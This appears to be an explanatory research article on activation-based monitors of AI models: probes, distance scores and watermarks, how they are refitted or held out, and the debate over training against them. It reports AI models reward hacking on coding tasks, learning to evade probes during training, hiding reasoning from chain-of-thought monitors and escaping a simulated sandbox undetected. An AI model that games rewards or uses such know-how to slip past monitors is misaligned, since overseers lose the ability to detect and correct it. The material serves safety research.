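The same reward calculation works for any monitor whose recall and false-positive rate are known. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance caught 41% of harmful cases on Llama-3-8B at a false-positive rate of 5%. If it did equally well on cheating code, with a solve rate of 35%, the penalty would have to exceed 5.4 points before trying to solve the problem earned more reward than cheating. That is nearly double the normal penalty in the coding experiment, and close to the size at which many runs ended in useless answers.

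Semantic evasion should also carry over to anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector misses any cheat whose activations look normal, so training would reinforce those cheats just as it reinforced the ones that probes missed.

Penalizing some aggregate statistics during GRPO would neither discourage cheating nor teach evasion. LCF and MTK are computed only from activations at the end of the prompt, which all the answers in a group share. Every answer would therefore get the same penalty, and subtracting the group average would cancel it. To be useful here, these scores would have to be computed from activations in the answer.

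When a monitor reads the answer, its score can depend on the answer's length. Wong and colleagues rejected simple probes that averaged over all tokens or read only the last one because, in early experiments, their scores depended heavily on length and models easily evaded them as answers grew longer during training. For probes that average, this is the dilution described earlier, in which extra harmless tokens lower the score of an unchanged cheat.

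Many aggregate statistics share one of these designs. A mean distance would be diluted in the same way, while the distance scores that Chen and colleagues tested use only the last token of the answer. EigenTrack's fixed window avoids some of the dilution, but a developer still has to combine the windows of a long answer. Wong and colleagues chose a probe that learned from labels which tokens are most informative and gives them more weight. A statistic fitted only to normal data has no such labels to learn from, although it could use the most unusual window instead of the average.

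Ordinary learning would probably disturb a distance score more than a probe, because small shifts in many directions add up in the distance, as in the earlier example of decay. If reinforcement learning caused such a shift, nearly every answer would get the penalty, honest or not, and the penalty would again cancel out within each group. A penalty proportional to the distance would favour answers whose activations stayed close to the original model's. That might work somewhat like KL regularisation and help keep the model honest, or it might penalise the model for learning anything new. None of these experiments tested such a penalty.

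In one case, an aggregate statistic might detect something that a linear probe misses. Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the linear trace of an image's background from one layer of a vision model during training. Afterwards, a new linear probe at that layer could barely detect the background (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe could detect it with an AUROC above 0.98. The average activations for the two backgrounds had become equal, but their covariance matrices still pointed in different directions.

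Suppose normal activations have variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, and harmful ones have the same average but variances of 1 and 4. A linear probe has no difference in averages to detect, and a spectral score has no difference in eigenvalues, which are 4 and 1 in both cases. But the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the normal centre is 4/4 + 1/1 = 2 for normal activations and 1/4 + 4/1 = 4.25 for harmful ones. A distance score might therefore detect information that a linear probe can no longer detect, unless training had also rewarded the model for keeping that distance low.

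## Keeping a monitor useful as the model changes

How long a monitor stays useful depends on whether the developer or the side trying to evade it adapts last, and on what each side knows. A user who tries one prompt after another against a fixed detector adapts last. During training, the developer can adapt last by refitting the monitor on the current model's activations. The developer can also keep part of the monitor secret or leave a monitor out of training, so that the other side learns less about the monitoring.

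### Refitting during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes experiments that trained a model against a learned probe. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored their activations, and training adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. The researchers then either left the probe fixed or refitted it. To refit a harmfulness probe, they ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the changed model and updated the probe on the new activations, so they needed no new labels.

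The models evaded the fixed probes, but when the researchers refitted the probes, the models became less harmful and did better on an honesty benchmark.

The fixed probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted in the direction that lowered its score, until even the harmful ones were on the safe side of the threshold. But new linear probes fitted to these models could still tell the two groups apart about as well as before, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models.

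A shift like this can be easy to repair. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for harmless answers and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Training then lowers every score by 3.

| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| After training, old threshold | 2.33 | Almost 0% | 9% |
| After training, new threshold | −0.67 | 1% | 95% |

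The developer needs only harmless answers to find the new threshold. The false alarms also stop in this example, so a monitor that suddenly stops flagging harmless traffic is worth checking.

A new threshold can't correct for every change, though. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. Fitting a new probe after each step worked about as well as updating the old one, although some later layers then became harder to monitor.

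After the models were trained against refitted probes, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99) about as well as in the original models. These results are for held-out examples of the kind the probes were fitted on. On the honesty benchmark, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training. That is a small drop, but the probes had been fitted on models told to lie, and even before training they were not good at detecting lies that a model tells under pressure.

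The fall in harmful answers also overstates how much the replies improved. Besides the garbled replies mentioned earlier, which were especially common on the Mistral model, some replies changed the subject. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. When the researchers ran a new probe on a similar reply, the average score was in the harmless range, but the word "bomb" scored highest, so the probe may partly detect a dangerous topic rather than harm. The models in the honesty experiment did not have this problem and gave coherent answers that challenged false premises.

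The researchers also attacked the trained models with methods that did not target the probes, and they describe the results as a proof of concept. In one test, they removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals. This raised the harm score of the ordinary Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the models trained against refitted probes by no more than 0.07. The small change is limited evidence of robustness, because those models rarely refused openly and so had little refusal to remove.

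### Probes that only judge answers

A developer can reduce the pressure on a model to evade a probe by using the probe's score only to choose which answers to reinforce. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared this approach with backpropagating through the score, which can change the activations directly. They used learned probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training.

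In the first approach, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. A probe picked the least toxic and most toxic replies, and training made the less toxic one more likely than the other. In a comparison run, a classifier that read the text picked the replies instead. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
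|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes lost more accuracy when the text classifier picked the replies than when a probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's preferences favors keeping the features that the probe reads. But each row is a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. The new probes' score of 0.770 is also odd, because a newly fitted probe should do at least as well as an old one. There may have been too few toxic replies left for the new probes to learn from.

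In the second approach, the model was trained on toxic comments, with a penalty on toxic activations applied by training through the score. It gave toxic replies to 35% of prompts, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training had AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958, slightly below the 0.974 without the penalty, and new probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered all the scores and kept their order, which a new threshold can correct. They conclude that using ten probes adds little when the developer can refit one.

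Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* goes further by removing any direct reward for changing activations. The company trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Learned probes flagged doubtful claims, the model wrote corrections or retractions, and other probes graded them. During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model in training could therefore earn a higher reward only by changing what it wrote.

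Afterwards, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. Goodfire takes this as a sign that changing behaviour is easier than changing representations. But the training did not reward the model for changing its representations, so the result is evidence about whether probes decay during ordinary learning, not about whether models can evade them. Fel and colleagues used a similar frozen reader, and their original probe lost about a tenth of its accuracy.

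Goodfire's headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, also depends on using the probes after training to check claims as the model writes and choose the best of 32 possible corrections. The change in the model itself accounts for only 10 percentage points. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it was corrected as it wrote, roughly the same as the trained model without corrections.

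Goodfire spent about $2,500 on 360 training steps with this approach. The same budget would have paid for three to five steps with a language model judge that searches the web. But a frozen copy receives only the text, so this reward loses the main advantage of activation monitoring, which is the chance to detect information that the model represents internally but doesn't write. Semantic evasion also remains possible.

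### Keeping part of the monitor secret

Keeping a monitor secret gives little protection if an adversary can work out how it behaves. Borji's adversary defeated a Mahalanobis detector fitted to separate data, because two samples of normal activations have similar averages and covariances. Probes have the same weakness, since anyone with the model and some labelled text can train a similar probe.

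Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, therefore used random directions as a secret key. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its activations moved towards those directions when it wrote a harmful answer and away from them otherwise. The monitor measures how well an answer's activations align with the key. Unlike a probe, which learns its direction from the model, this monitor uses directions that the developer chose before fine-tuning the model. Scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

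The adversary in the tests knew the method but not the key. It could not query the real detector and could practise only on a stand-in. The table gives the share of harmful answers each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Reads | Attack that ignores the monitor | Attack that practised on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
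| Learned probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The paper emphasises the last column, where the watermark's miss rate is less than half that of any rival. But the adversary's harmful answers were easier to catch when it practised against the wrong key than when it ignored the monitor. If the adversary can choose between the two attacks, the watermark has a smaller advantage, with a worst miss rate of 68% compared with 88 to 93% for the others.

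Practising on several keys did not help the adversary much. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts produced harm and evaded four stand-in detectors at once. Six of those 16 also evaded a fifth detector, but with so few cases, the true rate of transfer to a new key could be from 18 to 61%.

Aremu and colleagues make no claim about an adversary who can query the detector. A service that visibly blocks flagged answers provides that kind of feedback, so the method suits silent monitoring better. The method also doesn't protect against a training process that includes the detector's score in its reward, because the score reveals which answers evade the keyed detector.

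Adding a secret to an aggregate statistic is harder. Secretly rotating the model's activations and adjusting the weights to compensate would not protect a Mahalanobis distance, because the distance fitted to the rotated model gives every text exactly the same score as before. An adversary could therefore practise on the public version.

A developer could instead measure the distance in 20 secret, randomly chosen directions out of 4,096. In the earlier example, misconduct shifted the activation by ten standard deviations in one direction, which adds 100 to the full squared distance. Twenty random directions would capture 20/4,096 of that on average, or about 0.5. Normal scores average 20 and vary by about 6, so the monitor would hardly ever detect the misconduct. The watermark avoids this problem because fine-tuning puts the signal where the key can detect it, but the fine-tuning requires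 labelled examples of harm.

### Monitors kept out of training

A developer can also train against one monitor and keep another to check the result. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report, recommends holding out the most informative and fragile sources of evidence. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, adds in a summary that a held-out source should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the one used in training.

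The value of a second monitor depends on how far its misses overlap with the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, together they miss 6%. For 1,000 harmful cases:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
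| Both monitors catch | 810 | 860 |
| Only the first catches | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second catches | 90 | 40 |
| Both miss | 10 | 60 |

The second monitor also adds false alarms. In the service with a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch nine more harmful requests if the two monitors' errors were independent, but only four more if they overlapped. If each monitor had a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms were independent, the second would add about 9,900 false alarms.

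If two monitors miss some of the same cheating, training against one can make the other much less effective. Suppose training against the first monitor leaves only the kinds of cheating that it misses. The held-out monitor still catches 90% of what remains if the two monitors' errors are independent, but only 40% if they overlap. This drop occurs even though training never used the held-out monitor's score and the model's encoding of each text has not changed.

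The available evidence suggests that similar monitors overlap substantially. Wong and colleagues found that held-out judges that read text lost roughly three-quarters as much accuracy as the judge used in training. Johnston and colleagues found that two aggregate statistics, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, did well and badly on almost the same tasks. A developer who trained against one of these and held out the other would probably gain little.

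Two monitors can miss the same cases even when their probes have quite different directions, because in a space with so many dimensions, such probes can still give similar scores to the same texts. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to separate samples of the same data and found that the average cosine between their directions was only 0.25, or about 75 degrees. They suggest that such probes are less likely to fail together. Counting how many of the same harmful cases both monitors miss is a more reliable test than comparing their directions.

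Monitors that use different evidence, such as activations, written reasoning and the results of hidden software tests, are less likely to fail together. How a developer combines them also affects how much they catch. OpenAI follows its activation probes with a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Two checks that each independently catch 90% of harmful activity will together catch 81% if the second sees only what the first flagged. If both examine everything and either can raise the alarm, they will catch 99% but produce more false alarms.

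A held-out monitor can also lose its independence gradually, if a developer keeps retraining a model until the monitor stops raising alarms.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many researchers object to training a model on signals from tools that read its internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in his essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should never do this. He worries that a model may learn to evade the tools that auditors rely on without behaving any better. A developer might not notice, because evasion and real improvement both produce low scores.

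In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, argues for more experiments on both the benefits of such training and its risks to interpretability tools. The main potential benefit is a training signal for behaviour that text does not reveal. A model that learns only from judgements of its answers may learn to look honest without being honest, and a signal from its activations might be harder to satisfy that way.

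Goodfire's middle position is that probes may evaluate answers, but models should not be trained through them. The results for learned probes support that distinction. Training through a fixed probe has failed often enough that few people would defend it. The disagreement is about refitted probes, scores used only as a reward, and frozen copies.

One crux is whether a successful refit shows that no oversight has been lost. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* treats the high AUROCs of its new probes as evidence against a complete ban. A supporter of the ban could answer that a new probe needs labelled examples, so it can recover only properties that someone already knows to look for. An auditor searching for an unknown form of deception has no such examples. The experiments were also small, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and at most 50 training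 steps, and the paper leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

A ban on training against probes protects less than it seems to if ordinary training on text damages probes just as much. In Wehner and Fritz's study, training against a text classifier damaged probes more than training against the probes did, but this was one noisy run on toxicity and doesn't settle the question. The researchers also could not tell whether their models had stopped producing toxic internal representations or had only stopped writing toxic replies.

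A blind audit would be a better test. One team would give several models a hidden fault, then train some of them against probes for a related property and others on text alone. A second team, not told what the fault was, would try to find it with tools that were not used in training. If the second team succeeded equally often with both groups, under strong optimisation and on large models, a complete ban on training against probes would be hard to defend. If it failed more often on the models trained against probes, successfully refitting probes for known properties would be weak evidence that auditors could find unknown faults.

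The same test could include an anomaly detector, because building one doesn't require knowing the fault in advance. So far, almost all the evidence in the dispute has come from learned probes.

### Refitting an aggregate statistic

Aggregate statistics are easy to refit. To refit a Mahalanobis distance, the developer runs harmless texts through the new model and recomputes the average, covariance matrix and threshold. LCF needs only 200 clean prompts for each kind of use. MTK needs new activations for its 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.

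The difficult part is finding normal data that the developer can trust. One option is to run a fixed set of harmless texts through every new version of the model. People can check these texts carefully once, and later versions of the model can't add misconduct to them. But the texts may stop resembling what the model does. For example, short coding answers from last year are a poor guide to what is normal for an agent that now works for hours.

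The other option is to use the current model's own answers, which are up to date but may already include misconduct. In the earlier example of an idealised monitor with 20 directions and a threshold of about 38, misconduct might shift activations by ten standard deviations in one direction. If some of the "normal" data contain this misconduct, they raise the estimated variance in that direction and pull the average towards the misconduct.

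| Share of misconduct in the "normal" data | Average score of a harmful case |
|---|---|
| 0% | 120 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 5% | 35 |
| 10% | 27 |

At 5% contamination, the average harmful case falls below the threshold. The threshold would probably also rise if the developer set it on the same data. Real contamination could be far higher, since leading open models cheated in at least half of their runs in Goodfire's study of reward hacking. A developer would have to filter such data with hidden tests or another monitor before refitting the statistic, and any cases the filter missed would still affect the fit.

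Repeatedly refitting the monitor on recent traffic can also hide a gradual decline. If each version of the model is slightly worse than the last, and each refit uses the latest version as the baseline, the monitor may never detect a large change. Keeping the original statistic alongside the refitted one would help, because the developer could compare each new version with the first as well as with its predecessor.

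An aggregate statistic could also show when a probe needs refitting. In the earlier example, training lowered every probe score by three standard deviations. That adds at least 3² = 9 to the full squared distance, which is too little to notice in a single text because the distance normally varies by about 90. Averaging over 10,000 harmless texts reduces that variation to about 0.9, so a rise of 9 would stand out. Ordinary learning can also move activations, so an alarm would be a reason to check the probe but wouldn't show that the model had evaded it.

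After any refit, the developer still needs some harmful examples to test whether the monitor works. These can come from a fixed collection, because they are used only to measure recall, not to fit the monitor. Without them, the developer could not tell if a refitted monitor with no false positives also caught nothing harmful.

### The December 2026 findings on monitorability

In December 2026, AISI's Taylor and colleagues reported that models are becoming harder to monitor. Their findings mostly concern monitors that are language models reading text. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one advanced AI agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. The findings therefore don't show that monitors using probes or aggregate statistics are becoming less effective.

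*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

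In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of rounds, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all rounds if it attempted an escape in all the others. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

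OpenAI's researchers also expect larger, more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki et al. (2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. The team calls its measures imperfect.

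Reasoning that never appears in text still happens in the activations, so these trends make activation monitors more valuable if they work. UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, lists activations among five sources of evidence. In Taylor's summary, methods that read a model's internals are a promising fallback but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

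Taylor also wants researchers to measure how far representations drift during reinforcement learning and whether the drift makes new monitors harder to build. A developer could do this for a distance or spectral score by refitting the score on each saved version of a model and testing it on the same harmful texts.
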